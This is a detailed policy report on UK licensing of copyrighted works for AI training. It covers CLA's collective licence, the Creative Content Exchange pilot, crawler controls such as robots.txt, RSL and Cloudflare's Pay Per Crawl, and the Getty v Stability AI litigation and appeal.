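CLA collects the fee and sends it to ALCS and PLS, which pay authors and publishers. The two groups have argued before about how to divide the money. *Licensing in practice* (Faulder, 2021) describes a 2015 valuation, the first independent decision on how to share CLA's revenue. The valuer required publishers to answer questions about which rights they owned, checked their answers against contracts and studied what customers copied. An equivalent exercise for AI would have to settle who owns the training right, and developers would have to provide information about what they had used.

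Every figure in this example is an assumption, including the deduction rates and the split between authors and publishers. A developer pays £1 million a year to train on 100,000 books, and CLA treats each book equally. CLA keeps 10% for its costs and divides the rest equally between authors and publishers. ALCS then keeps 10% of the authors' share, and PLS keeps 5% of the publishers' share.

| Stage (all figures assumed) | Amount per book |
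|---|---|
| Developer's fee | £10.00 |
| Left after CLA's costs | £9.00 |
| Author's half, before ALCS's costs | £4.50 |
| Paid to the author | £4.05 |
| Publisher's half, before PLS's costs | £4.50 |
| Paid to the publisher | £4.28 |

An author with three books in the scheme would receive £12.15 a year, and a publisher with 200 would receive about £855. Giving authors 70% instead of half would raise the author's payment to £17.01. If ten developers each paid the same fee, the author would receive £121.50 even with an equal split. The number of customers and how much they are willing to pay could therefore matter more to authors than the percentages the CMOs negotiate.

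Direct deals for selected books can pay far more. Ed Newton-Rex of Fairly Trained told the committee that HarperCollins had licensed books to AI companies for $5,000 each. At that price, 100,000 books would cost $500 million. PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, an account of an event for independent publishers, puts all known AI data licensing revenue since 2023 at $3.2 billion. A developer is unlikely to spend nearly a sixth of that on one collective licence, particularly for a catalogue it did not select.

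CLA could also divide the money unequally, for example by paying more for longer books or for journals that developers particularly want. For RAG, though not for training, it could pay by use.

### The timetable and take-up

In April 2025, PLS and ALCS agreed to the development of the licence. In an announcement carried by ALPSP (2025), a trade body for scholarly publishers, they said CLA would make the licence available to developers in the third quarter of that year. CLA said in its own announcement that it mainly wanted to help authors and publishers who could not negotiate direct deals.

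The partners missed that date. PLS had opened a consultation on the training licence by 19 June, according to ALPSP's *CLA generative AI training licensing* (2025). The Professional Publishers Association (PPA), the magazine publishers' trade body, told its members that the consultation ran until 22 August and asked publishers whether they would consider opting in and what worried them. By then, the quarter in which CLA had planned to start selling the licence was already half over. In December CLA gave 2026 as the launch year.

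PLS opened the scheme to publishers at the London Book Fair in March 2026, inviting them to supply content. Several organisations called this a launch, but the PPA called it a step towards the full launch, and Tom West, the chief executive of PLS, described it as a "first stage" of "engagement and collaboration". CLA was then in early discussions with AI companies.

By July more than 250 British publishers had opted in, according to Books+Publishing's *More than 250 UK publishers opt in to collective AI licensing scheme*. That is about 6% of the number PLS represents, though the comparison is rough because publishers from outside PLS can join. The figure also doesn't show how many works they offered. A large academic publisher could contribute more text than 100 small presses, and a publisher that opts in might include only a few old titles.

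Asking publishers and authors one by one is slow. *The Third Option*, a July 2026 article on scholarly publishing, warns that opt-in campaigns for existing works have high transaction costs and uncertain results. It proposes asking authors for permission when a journal accepts their article, as a routine part of publishing. CLA could gradually build a catalogue of new work that way, but it would still have to seek permission for older books and articles.

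As of early December 2026, developers can ask CLA for terms, but it is unclear whether any are using the licence. CLA's website refers to the launch of "the world's first voluntary collective licence for generative AI training" but lists no standard price or customers. In the autumn, PLS was still describing collective licensing as "a possible route" that "could" give publishers more control. CLA may have signed a developer privately, but it would have good reason to publicise its first customer, because the news would help persuade more publishers to join.

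### Who might buy it

West told Press Gazette that large AI companies would want the licence because publishers are blocking more crawlers, which makes good material harder to obtain, and because the companies face a growing number of copyright cases. He also thought they were beginning to realise that they could not keep taking income away from the people who produce their material. The first reason is the most convincing, because it applies even to a developer that expects to win in court. The third depends on companies paying for a benefit that their competitors would share.

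CLA's market research found another group of customers. Dederding told the Lords committee that businesses wanted high-quality text to train small language models for their own use or for clients, and that they were anxious to comply with copyright law. A bank, for example, might fine-tune a model in Britain on legal and financial publications that it could not easily replace with free web pages.

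PLS reports that AI companies most want news, scientific journals, medical literature, reference works and material in several languages. Large publishers own much of the news and journal content and can sell it themselves, so CLA's advantage is more likely to be in specialist material scattered among many small publishers, which West said companies would find difficult to gather on their own.

Most authors seem willing in principle to license their work collectively for AI training. In an ALCS survey reported in Publishers Weekly's *U.K. authors weigh in on AI licensing in new survey*, about 81% said they would welcome such an arrangement, but 91% wanted to give permission for the use of their work and 96% wanted fair compensation. The survey took place before anyone could tell authors what a licence might pay, and an author who supports fair compensation might still decline an offer of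 £4.05.

### The workplace licence

CLA already permits some uses of AI under a different arrangement. Since 1 May 2025, its new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have allowed staff to put published material into prompts (Mishcon de Reya, *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use*, 2025). A drug company employee, for example, could upload a journal article to a chatbot and ask for a summary. The licence restricts what the company can do with the answers.

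This permission does not cover training the underlying model, a limit set out in PPA's *PLS consultation on workplace generative AI licensing proposal* when PLS consulted publishers on the plan. If the drug company wanted to fine-tune its own model on thousands of articles, it would need the newer licence or agreements with the publishers. CLA also planned a more expensive version of its workplace licence that would include RAG, so the two licences could overlap when a company builds a search tool for its staff.

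| | Workplace permission | Generative AI licence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended customers | Companies and public bodies whose staff use AI tools | AI developers and organisations building their own models or tools |
| What it allows | Using published material in prompts | Training, fine-tuning and RAG |
| How CLA sells it | As part of an existing type of licence | On terms tailored to the customer |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since May 2025 | Open to enquiries, with no named customer |

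The workplace permission was much easier for CLA to introduce because CLA could add it to a licence that thousands of organisations were used to renewing. The PPA said that licensing to businesses and the public sector earned its members millions of pounds a year. That income shows that a collective system can charge for AI-related uses when its customers already accept that they need permission. It is weaker evidence about companies such as Google, which do not accept that they need permission to train on the open web.

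### Disputes over price

A developer that finds CLA's terms unreasonable can go to the Copyright Tribunal, a specialist body that hears disputes between users and collective licensing bodies. Under the 1988 Act, an organisation that represents users can challenge a proposed licensing scheme before it starts. An individual company can challenge the terms it receives or a refusal to license it, for both standard tariffs and individually tailored licences.

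The tribunal can confirm the terms or change them to what it considers reasonable in the circumstances. It must consider the terms available to others in similar situations, so that a CMO does not discriminate between them without good reason. Either side can appeal to the courts on a point of law.

Finding a fair price for AI training would be difficult because few direct deals have published prices. The tribunal might consider confidential contracts, but it would still have to decide how much of each payment was for training.

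The Copyright Tribunal mainly protects users from a collective management organisation that controls many works. It cannot make a developer buy a licence, and authors cannot use it to seek a higher fee from the developer. It has no general power to review a contract between one publisher and one AI company. Right holders who join a collective licence therefore accept a form of price control that they can avoid in a direct deal.

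### Music and pictures

The BPI, the record labels' trade body, said that collective licences earn only a fraction of direct rates. It had no British collective licence for AI to compare with, so it was presumably drawing on other uses of recordings, such as broadcasting. A label that negotiates alone can refuse an offer or sell exclusive access. Under a collective licence it usually gives up both options, and the customer can challenge the price at the Copyright Tribunal.

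The comparison also concerns what labels earn, which may differ from what musicians earn. PPL normally divides broadcast income equally between the performers and the record company. Under a direct licence, the performers' share depends on their contracts with the label. Performers could therefore earn more from a collective licence at a lower price, while the label earns less. PPL nevertheless told the government that it preferred voluntary deals, as did PRS for Music.

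Merlin negotiates digital licences on behalf of many independent labels at once, but its members can decide whether to join each deal. It has agreements with Udio and ElevenLabs, an AI audio company that also offers a music generator. A developer can license a large catalogue through one negotiation, and small labels have more bargaining power than they would alone.

These agreements are the best evidence in music that collective bargaining can produce AI deals. But AI music companies depend on the labels' cooperation and, as Newton-Rex told the Communications and Digital Committee, fear that the labels will sue them. CLA therefore cannot assume that its customers will agree to deals as Merlin's did.

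Licensing songs differs from licensing recordings. PRS mainly manages the rights to perform and broadcast songs, while training involves copying them. Music publishers license copying directly or through another body, MCPS, so a collective training licence would need the publishers' agreement too. In Sweden, PRS's counterpart STIM introduced a licence for AI training in September 2025, whose first customer was a start-up called Songfox. The example is encouraging, but one start-up customer is far from an established market.

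Visual artists have had even less success finding buyers. Reema Selhi, head of policy at DACS, told the committee that 84% of the 1,000 artists in its survey would license their work to AI companies if they were paid. DACS then approached almost all the companies that make image generators. Many replied that they would wait for the outcome of the government's consultation.

DACS also has a bank of about 200,000 high-quality images, some not available anywhere else. No AI company had paid to use it. Selhi said companies thought they could probably get such pictures for free elsewhere. She saw more promise in fine-tuning, where a fashion brand might pay a living artist to use the look of a whole collection. An artist with a recognisable style could earn a worthwhile fee this way, but a photographer whose pictures are valuable to developers only in very large numbers would gain little.

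DACS and PICSEL have stayed out of CLA's AI licence partly because they do not know where developers get their images. The same painting might appear on a book cover, inside a magazine and in a visitor's photograph of a gallery. CLA could license the copies in publications, but a developer that took the picture from a website would need someone else's permission. Selhi said DACS could not work out how to join without more disclosure. Legislation on input transparency would therefore help visual artists both design and enforce a licence.

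### Schemes abroad

In November 2026 Yahoo became the first licensee of a collective scheme for AI uses of publishers' content. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that payments depend on whether an AI product retrieves an article, uses it to check a fact or displays it in an answer, and on whether the product credits the publisher.

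Yahoo's agreement is good evidence that a company will buy a collective licence for AI products that draw on publishers' work. It does not show what a licence for training should cost, because the payments depend on uses that Yahoo can observe after the model is built. CLA could adopt a similar method for RAG if developers agreed to report their use and let someone check the figures.

Other countries' CMOs have also found it easier to license the use of works in prompts than in training. The Australian Copyright Agency's *Collective licensing for AI* (2026) says the agency extended its annual business licence in May 2025 so that staff could put news content into AI tools. The agency planned to add other material, such as journal articles, in mid-2026. In May 2026 it was still consulting its members on RAG and model development.

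Australia is a useful comparison because its government had already ruled out a data mining exception. CLA and DACS told the Lords committee that this was good for licensing, and Selhi said there was anecdotal evidence of more deals. But the Copyright Agency (2026) did not begin consulting its members on training licences until March. Ruling out an exception may encourage right holders and developers to negotiate, but a CMO still has to get its members' permission and agree terms with them.

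According to the Copyright Agency, the American Copyright Clearance Center offers both an annual licence with AI rights, which companies buy for their staff, and a separate AI Systems Training License. American developers can argue that fair use makes a training licence unnecessary, so sales of the training licence would be especially useful evidence of how much they value legal certainty and convenient access.

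### Extended collective licensing

The CLA's opt-in licence cannot cover works whose owners do not respond or cannot be found. Extended collective licensing (ECL) covers non-members' works unless they opt out. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 and regulations made in 2014 allow ECL in the UK, but only the Secretary of State can authorise a scheme. The Intellectual Property Office handles applications, and others can comment before a decision is made.

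A CMO that applies must show that its representation of right holders and works of the relevant type is significant, and that a substantial proportion of its members have given informed consent. It must also show that it has adequate ways to publicise the scheme, let people opt out, contact non-members and pay them. The rules do not set a minimum percentage for representation, so ministers have to judge each case.

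For books, CLA's members represent thousands of publishers and authors, but many of these joined for photocopying and similar uses. To judge whether CLA meets the test, ministers would have to decide whether to count all 4,500 of PLS's publishers or only those that had agreed to AI licensing. The test would be harder to meet for ordinary web pages, because no CMO represents a significant share of the people who write them.

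No extended collective licensing scheme was operating in March 2026, more than a decade after the regulations were made. CLA once applied to run one for its existing licences but withdrew. An applicant has to do a lot of preparation and takes on duties to people who have never joined it. An applicant for an AI scheme would also have to persuade its own members that it was acceptable to include non-members' work without asking them, after the creative industries had spent more than a year opposing an opt-out exception.

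Unlike the opt-out exception, extended collective licensing would require developers to pay for the works they used and the collective management organisation to set aside money for non-members. But both depend on owners knowing that they can opt out. Newton-Rex told the committee that when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of those eligible opted out. Some had missed the email and others were unsure what it meant.

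Extended collective licensing would give developers a larger catalogue and greater legal certainty, which might make a collective licence worth buying, but it would not oblige them to buy one. If the Copyright Licensing Agency has started slowly mainly because companies can train elsewhere or use free material, adding the works of non-members will not change that.

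## The Creative Content Exchange and paid access for web crawlers

The government is also helping to build the Creative Content Exchange (CCE), a marketplace meant to let museums, archives and eventually other owners list digitised material for AI developers and other businesses to license. Some website owners are trying to charge developers automatically each time a crawler requests a page. Sellers can use either method without joining a collective management organisation or negotiating each deal from scratch. There is very little public evidence that either has earned British owners much money.

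### The pilot and its funding

The government proposed the exchange in June 2025, in its plan for the creative industries. In her March statement to Parliament, Liz Kendall named UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds research, as the funder and the culture department as the sponsor. A team at the Natural History Museum runs the pilot. The marketplace should be "self-sustaining and commercially independent" by 2030, according to UKRI's *Creative Content Exchange*.

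According to the UK government's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance*, twelve institutions joined the pilot in January 2026. They are the V&A, the Science Museum Group, the Natural History Museum, Royal Museums Greenwich, the Royal Armouries, Imperial War Museums, the National Archives, the National Portrait Gallery, the National Library of Scotland, the botanic gardens at Kew, Historic England, and Oxford University's museums, libraries and gardens.

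Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, had told peers that the National Archives, the British Library and the BBC held a "gold-mine" of data. Of the three, only the National Archives was among the first 12.

The exchange can take text, images, audio, video and datasets. Kew, for instance, might offer photographs of pressed plants, each with the species, date and place of collection, to a company building a plant identification tool. Many museum objects are old enough to be out of copyright. For those, a buyer would mainly pay for good files, reliable descriptions and convenient bulk downloads.

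Officials do not know how much businesses will pay to use public collections. Ruth Hannant, a director general at the culture department, said the pilot would test whether the collections have commercial value, whether owners and buyers can agree a fair exchange and whether the idea works on a larger scale. According to Pinsent Masons' *How the Creative Content Exchange plays into UK AI policy* (2026), she also wanted to know whether collections are worth more when a buyer can find them in one place.

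The museum hired Harbr Group, a small or medium-sized London company, to supply the platform for £500,000 before VAT. The contract has an estimated term of one year from February 2026 and may be extended for another year, according to the Natural History Museum's contract notice, *Creative Content Exchange Platform* (2026). UKRI also offered grants of up to £125,000 to organisations that wanted to join after the first group. According to UKRI's *R&D MAP Creative Content Exchange pilot*, they could spend the money on rights clearance, better catalogue data, pricing advice, staff or insurance, but not on long-term digitisation. This limits what can be learned from the pilot, because Hannant had said that much of the untapped material was not yet digital.

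### How a sale would work

The Natural History Museum's standard contract with content owners, the *Agreement for Participation in the Creative Content Exchange Project* (2026), leaves most of the work to the owner. The museum decides which organisations may use the platform and can show them samples. An organisation that wants a collection then applies to the owner, who sets the terms, signs a licence directly with the buyer and sends the invoice. The owner must clear any rights others hold in the material and bear the cost if someone brings an infringement claim against the museum. Owners pay no fee during the pilot but could be charged one afterwards.

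Owners have less freedom to turn buyers away than they would in private negotiations. They must approve a request unless they reasonably think it poses a material risk to them, their content or the project, and they must discuss any planned refusal with the museum first. But owners write the licence, so they could presumably allow research and forbid training commercial models.

The exchange is closer to a listings site than to a collective licence. UKRI promises "clear, standardised licensing terms" and provides templates, but a developer that wanted material from all 12 institutions might still need 12 licences. The exchange would save the developer time on finding collections and checking files, but perhaps less on agreeing terms.

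The government said the pilot would test "a range of commercial models" but did not name them. In late April, Baroness Twycross told the Lords for the government that pricing and terms of use were still undecided and that owners were expected to set their own (Parallel Parliament, *Arts*, 2026). Owners can upload files or connect their own databases through an API, so the platform could support both one-off sales and subscriptions.

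Nandy argued that a marketplace would help settle a fair payment, because at present "there is no agreed price". It can do this only if someone publishes what buyers pay. If owners and buyers keep their licences confidential, the next seller will know as little about prices as publishers now know about each other's deals with Google. Pinsent Masons also warned that small creators might not receive fair value if they had to set their own fee and negotiate it with a much larger company.

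### Whether the exchange has opened

The government aimed to have a pilot platform running by summer 2026. SXSW London's event page, *Creative Content Exchange*, advertised a live demonstration of a beta version, so some working software existed. But on 23 July UKRI still described the platform as "being developed", and it had given its second group of institutions until 30 April 2027 to make their content available.

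Neither UKRI nor the museum appears to have announced a full opening, a customer or a sale by early December 2026. Some organisations may already be using the platform without any announcement, because the pilot is small and closed and owners need the museum's consent to publicise their agreements with it. If the government has met its target, it has done so without telling potential buyers. Hannant had described a 12-month pilot with a review halfway through, and UKRI now expects it to run until mid-2027.

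Independent creators cannot list their work in the pilot. Twycross said the pilot was concentrating on large cultural institutions and referred questions about independents to the working group Kendall had announced in March. Buyers must also be organisations. Hannant thought the exchange could later give individuals a trusted way into the market, but the preparation would be a serious obstacle for them. UKRI's checklist for participating institutions, *Creative Content Exchange* (2026), asks for contacts to handle legal, collections, technical, product and commercial work, all of which a freelance illustrator would have to do themselves. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, one witness linked the exchange to developers' interest in large collections and said that small businesses and freelancers had no simple, practical way to license at scale.

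Even for a museum, the costs could be high compared with the income. An institution that spent the full £125,000 would need 25 sales to recover the money at a hypothetical £5,000 per licence. The coalition government backed a similar project, the online Copyright Hub, almost 15 years ago, but according to Pinsent Masons it "never took off as a universal licensing solution". The new exchange has better material to start with, but most owners won't think it worth joining until it attracts buyers, and buyers want to see plenty of content first.

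Crawlers already take material from cultural websites for free, which makes it harder for institutions to sell that material to AI developers. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh found that AI bots were straining institutions' computer systems and imposing "substantial and unsustainable costs", according to the Museums Association's *Sector warned of ‘acute threat’ posed by AI scraping bots* (2026). A museum could therefore be paying for extra server capacity because developers' bots are taking pictures it hopes to sell to them.

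### Robots.txt and the attempts to improve it

A website owner who wants to keep crawlers out usually starts with robots.txt, a plain text file at a fixed address on the site. A newspaper could use it to allow Googlebot, Google's search crawler, and block GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. A crawler that follows the convention reads the file, finds the rules for its name and skips the forbidden pages.

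A robots.txt file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it. The server will still send the page unless the owner has installed a separate block. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, stated in its 2022 standard for robots.txt that the rules are not a form of access control.

The file's legal status in the UK is also uncertain. Oliver Ilott, a senior technology official, told the Communications and Digital Committee in January 2026 that Britain has no opt-out system because it has no broad exception to opt out of. An entry in the file is useful evidence that the owner objected, but a missing entry should not count as consent. Pinsent Masons thought right holders would want assurance that choosing not to list works on the CCE would not count as consent either.

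Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of web publishers and technology companies introduced in September 2025, lets website owners set licence terms for crawlers as well as allow or forbid access. Owners add a line to robots.txt that links to a machine-readable file of terms. They can offer pages free, ask for credit, or charge by subscription, for each crawler visit or each time an AI system uses the content in an answer. The RSL Collective, a non-profit linked to the standard, also offers to negotiate for its members, much as a collective management organisation (CMO) would. But crawlers can ignore RSL terms as easily as the rest of robots.txt, and owners who charge for each answer have to rely on the AI developer to count how often their content is used.

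The IETF is working on a common vocabulary so that an owner can express a preference about AI training without naming every company's crawler. Its AI Preferences working group, formed in early 2025, drafted a set of terms and a way to attach them to a site or a single page. The group had hoped to finish in August 2025 but missed that date after disagreements about which uses to separate, and its documents were still drafts at the start of 2026. An agreed standard would make it harder for a developer to claim not to have understood an owner's wishes, but it would not make the developer follow them.

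Creative Commons, the non-profit behind a widely used set of free licences, began its CC Signals project as a way for owners to tell AI developers how they would like shared works to be used. After a workshop in London and a study of what large open collections need, it is now drafting a standard contract for bulk access through an API or a dataset download. Harris (2026), in *Advancing CC Signals*, expects a public test version in early 2027. The project aims for "reciprocity" from developers, which need not mean a fee. Like the CCE, it depends on developers preferring a clean, reliable supply to whatever they can scrape.

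| Tool | What the owner can do | What happens if a crawler ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Robots.txt | List the pages each crawler may visit | The crawler still gets the page |
| RSL | Link to terms and prices | The crawler still gets the page, but the owner has a record of the terms |
| IETF preferences (draft) | State a preference about AI uses | The crawler still gets the page |
| CC Signals (in development) | Attach a contract to bulk access | The owner could claim a breach if the developer had accepted the contract |
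| Cloudflare's controls | Block a crawler or demand payment | The crawler gets no page, if Cloudflare recognises it |

### Charging a crawler

Cloudflare handles traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, so it can stop a request before it reaches the site. In July 2025 it began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites, unless the owner chose otherwise, and started a private test of a service called Pay Per Crawl. Suppose a regional newspaper uses the service and charges one cent a page. A request for one of its articles would go through these steps:

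1. The crawler asks for the article and sends a digital signature with the request. Cloudflare checks the signature against a key that the crawler's operator has published, which makes it difficult for another bot to use the same name.
2. Cloudflare looks up the newspaper's rule for that crawler. If the rule is "allow", it sends the article free. If the rule is "block", it sends an error message.
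3. If the rule is "charge", Cloudflare replies with the web's standard code for "payment required" and the price of one cent.
4. The crawler leaves without the article or repeats the request and accepts the price. It can save time by stating the most it will pay in its first request.
5. Cloudflare sends the article and records the charge. It later collects the money from the operator and pays the newspaper.

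An operator without a Cloudflare payment account cannot complete the fourth step, so charging its crawler has the same effect as blocking it. The cent pays only for access, so the newspaper needs separate terms, perhaps in an RSL file, to specify whether the developer may train on the article, quote it in answers or do both.

The income depends on how many operators agree to pay. If crawlers made 200,000 requests a month and paid a cent for each, the newspaper would earn $2,000. If only the operators behind a tenth of those requests paid and the rest left, it would earn $200. Cloudflare does not appear to have published what crawlers have paid, or what any British site has received.

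Large publishers may gain more from blocking crawlers than from charging them for access. Neil Vogel, chief executive of the American magazine publisher People Inc., said in September 2025 that blocking crawlers through Cloudflare had led AI companies to negotiate. People Inc. announced an agreement with Microsoft two months later. A publisher of that size can use blocking to secure a direct deal, but a developer is unlikely to open negotiations with a local history website that blocks its crawler.

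### Evidence on compliance

TollBit, which sells tools for charging crawlers, found that about 13% of AI bot requests to sites on its network ignored robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in the last quarter of 2024. The company benefits if publishers distrust robots.txt, and it can only count bots it recognises. Most of the requests it counted complied, so robots.txt has some value. Google considers the file effective, but other witnesses told the Communications and Digital Committee that AI crawlers were ignoring it. They may have meant different companies' crawlers.

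Disguised crawlers are harder to measure. In August 2025 Cloudflare said it had registered new websites that no search engine had indexed and used robots.txt to forbid all crawlers. When its staff asked Perplexity's AI search service about the sites, it gave detailed answers about their contents. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, another appeared that presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity disputed the findings and said Cloudflare had attributed another company's traffic to it. The test is good evidence that somebody fetched the pages despite the instructions, but the claim that Perplexity ran the second crawler depends on Cloudflare's analysis of the traffic.

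Signatures help a site recognise crawlers whose operators choose to identify them. An operator that does not want to pay can omit the signature, identify its crawler as a browser and send requests from many IP addresses. Cloudflare can look for suspicious patterns, but stricter checks may also block human visitors or the screen readers that blind people use.

### Sending the bill afterwards

Some British publishers want to charge AI developers that took their articles without asking. In June 2026, 31 UK websites added "search-only contracts" to their terms and conditions with the backing of the Movement for an Open Web, a campaign group. The terms let search engines index the pages but forbid AI systems from copying or reusing the articles. They also set a charge for unauthorised scraping, typically £500 per article. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) describes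 how a publisher would question a chatbot to show that it had used an article, then invoice the company. If the company did not pay, the publisher could start a claim online for around £50 and argue the case in a county court without a lawyer.

The publishers would sue for breach of contract, so they might avoid the problem that UK copyright law does not cover copying abroad. At £500 each, 20 articles would reach the usual £10,000 limit for a small claim. A publisher could therefore make a worthwhile claim at little cost, which is rarely possible in a copyright case about a few articles.

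A publisher would first have to show that there was a contract. An AI company would probably argue that its crawler never saw the terms, let alone accepted them. But British courts have enforced terms on a notice against someone who did not sign anything. In *ParkingEye v Beavis* (2015), the Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge against a driver who overstayed in a car park with prominent signs. It ruled that the charge was not an unlawful penalty, because the operator had a legitimate interest in managing the spaces and the amount was not out of proportion to that interest. A publisher has a legitimate interest in controlling its articles, but it would have to justify charging £500 for a page that other sites offer to crawlers for a cent. Terms at the bottom of a web page are also much less prominent than a sign at the entrance to a car park.

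Proof could also be a problem. The campaigners think targeted questions can easily establish that a model has used an article. But a chatbot's correct answers could come from a copy on another site, or from one that a crawler made before the new terms existed. The publisher's server records would be better evidence if they show a named crawler fetching the page after the terms appeared. The publisher would also have to sue the right company, which may be an American parent rather than its British subsidiary.

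It is unclear whether any of the 31 sites has sent an invoice or started a claim since June. A small claims judgment would not bind other courts, but one win would probably encourage many more publishers to bring claims. A company might also pay a small bill to avoid a public hearing, which would leave the legal question unresolved.

### Pages that a site cannot protect

All these tools work only when a crawler visits a website. They cannot retrieve an article that Common Crawl downloaded in 2022, and a developer that already has a copy does not need to crawl the site for it again. Sites that publish new material every day are in a stronger position, particularly for retrieval-augmented generation, because AI search services must keep returning for the latest news.

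They also protect only the site that installs them. An author has no control over the robots.txt file of a bookshop, a social media platform or a pirate library. Ilott gave the Communications and Digital Committee the example of a blogger who quotes a novel in a review. The blog has no metadata marking which paragraphs are the novelist's, so a crawler cannot connect them with any opt-out she made elsewhere. The government's promised review of creator control is due to cover technical standards. A standard will help only if the sites that host copies preserve the metadata, which social media platforms do not always do.

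Publishers have the most to lose from blocking crawlers that bring them search traffic. Cloudflare calculated in June 2025 that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a website, compared with about 1,700 for OpenAI's and 73,000 for Anthropic's. A newspaper can therefore block Anthropic and lose almost no readers, but it could lose a large part of its audience by blocking Google, which has used the same crawler for its search results and its AI summaries. Nandy told the committee that a publisher whose opt-out removed it from search would have "effectively killed off your business before you have started". The competition authority's June ruling is meant to let publishers opt out of the AI summaries and stay in search. Until they can rely on it, publishers will find it easiest to charge companies that send them few readers and hardest to refuse Google, whose AI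 summaries worry them most.

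## Whether models trained abroad need a UK licence

US law decides whether a developer that trains in the United States needs permission to copy British works. If the developer can then sell its model in Britain without a licence, British right holders cannot threaten to sue under UK law, so they have little to bargain with.

At present, a developer can usually train a model abroad and offer it in the UK without a UK licence. After the High Court ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* in November 2025, Gringras and Righini (2025) concluded in *Sidley Discusses the UK's First Copyright vs. AI Decision* that companies training abroad "face little legal threat" in the UK. Getty has taken the case to the Court of Appeal, and a win there could give right holders a claim over some models trained abroad.

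### Getty's case against Stability AI

Getty Images licenses photographs, illustrations and video to newspapers, advertisers and other businesses. The detailed captions on its pictures make them especially useful for training image models. Stability AI, a UK-registered company, offers Stable Diffusion, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions. Getty alleged that Stability had scraped millions of its pictures without consent to train several versions of the model.

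Mrs Justice Joanna Smith heard *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025) over 12 days in June 2025. Getty dropped much of its case shortly before closing submissions. Both sides agreed that training had involved copying Getty's works. Stability acknowledged that the pictures in the dataset were downloaded to Amazon's cloud servers, and that the chips used for training held further temporary copies.

| Main claims | What Getty alleged | Result |
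|---|---|---|
| Training | Stability copied pictures in the UK to develop the model | Dropped, because there was no evidence that training took place in the UK |
| Output | Stable Diffusion produced images that infringed copyright | Dropped, after Stability blocked the prompts Getty had used as examples |
| Database right | Stability infringed the separate right in Getty's database | Dropped, because it depended on the first two claims |
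| Secondary infringement | Stability imported and distributed an infringing copy, the model itself | Dismissed, and now under appeal |
| Trade marks | Some of the model's images carried versions of Getty's watermarks | Getty won in part, on older versions of the model |

According to Stability's solicitors, Bird & Bird, Getty relied on facts such as Stability's British registration and its employment of developers in the UK to infer that the company had copied pictures there. This was enough to keep the claim going when Stability tried to end it in 2023, but Getty never found evidence to support the inference. If the law had required Stability to disclose where it trained its model, both sides might have avoided that part of the trial.

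In December 2025, the judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* formally dismissed the copyright and database claims that Getty had abandoned (Smith, 2025). She had the order record the abandonment so that nobody could later suggest that the court had ruled on those claims. The case therefore did not test the government's view that commercial training in the UK generally requires a licence.

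Hersey (2025) reported in *Getty granted appeal bid in UK AI images dispute but costs mount* that each side had spent more than £7 million by then. Getty has to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, including almost £4.4 million before the final amount is calculated. Few British rights holders could risk costs this large.

### Why the High Court ruled for Stability

UK copyright law distinguishes between copying a work and dealing in the copies afterwards. Printing pirated novels in Britain is primary infringement. Importing pirated novels printed abroad is secondary infringement if the importer knows or has reason to believe they are infringing copies and does not want them only for private use. Under section 27 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article is an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright.

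Getty applied the same reasoning to Stable Diffusion, arguing that the model's weights were the article and that Stability had made them by training the model. If Stability had done the training in Britain, it would have copied Getty's pictures there, so making the weights would have infringed copyright. On this argument, it did not matter that the finished model contained none of the pictures.

Stability replied that an "article" had to be a physical object, which would exclude a downloaded model. The judge disagreed. Parliament passed the Act when people stored electronic copies on floppy disks and magnetic tape, but courts generally interpret old laws to cover new technology. The Act already treated storage "in any medium" as copying, and she saw no reason to protect authors less because a copy reached the country over the internet. *Getty Images v Stability AI*, by the law firm CMS, agrees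 with her, because otherwise a model on a USB stick could infringe copyright while the same model downloaded could not.

Stability won with its other argument, that an infringing copy must be a copy. Getty relied on *Sony v Ball*, in which a memory chip counted as an infringing copy only while it briefly held a protected work. The judge thought the comparison helped Stability, because Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained Getty's pictures. Training had changed the weights, but in her view they were "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt".

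The technical evidence supported the judge. LAION-5B, one of the datasets used in training, is about 220 terabytes, while the weights of early versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, roughly 64,000 times smaller. The judge accepted an expert's evidence that a file of that size could not hold all the training images. It could still hold a few, and the experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical versions of some training images. But Getty did not claim that the model had memorised any of its pictures, and the judge found no evidence that it had.

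Her ruling depends heavily on that concession. CMS points out that a model trained on a single work would inevitably contain a copy of it. The firm thought her result was logical but would have preferred her to say that Stable Diffusion was *no longer* an infringing copy.

Getty also warned that developers could avoid British copyright law by copying works abroad and "importing the fruits of those acts into the UK". The judge replied that Parliament could not have meant the import rules to cover a model that was not itself an infringing copy. Getty's warning fairly describes what developers can now do, but it is a stronger reason for Parliament to consider changing the law than for a court to stretch the meaning of "copy".

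### The appeal

Mrs Justice Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the meaning of "infringing copy" was a point "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". No court had previously considered how the term applied to an AI model. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

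Getty's main ground is that the Act defines an infringing copy by how it was made and does not separately require it to be a copy. According to Popple and Acton (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, Getty also argues that the judge looked only at the finished model and ignored its development. It says she interpreted "making" too narrowly, as recording information rather than producing the weights, and wrongly used the Act's definition of copying to limit its definition of an infringing copy.

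The wording of section 27 gives Getty a serious case because it refers to the making of an article and not to what the article contains. But a broad reading could have strange results. If making an infringing copy along the way were enough, a British company could be liable for importing an entirely original report because the consultant who wrote it in Canada had photocopied a textbook without permission and learned from it. Getty could answer that training is different because the copies directly change the model's weights. The judges would then have to decide how closely the copying and the product must be connected.

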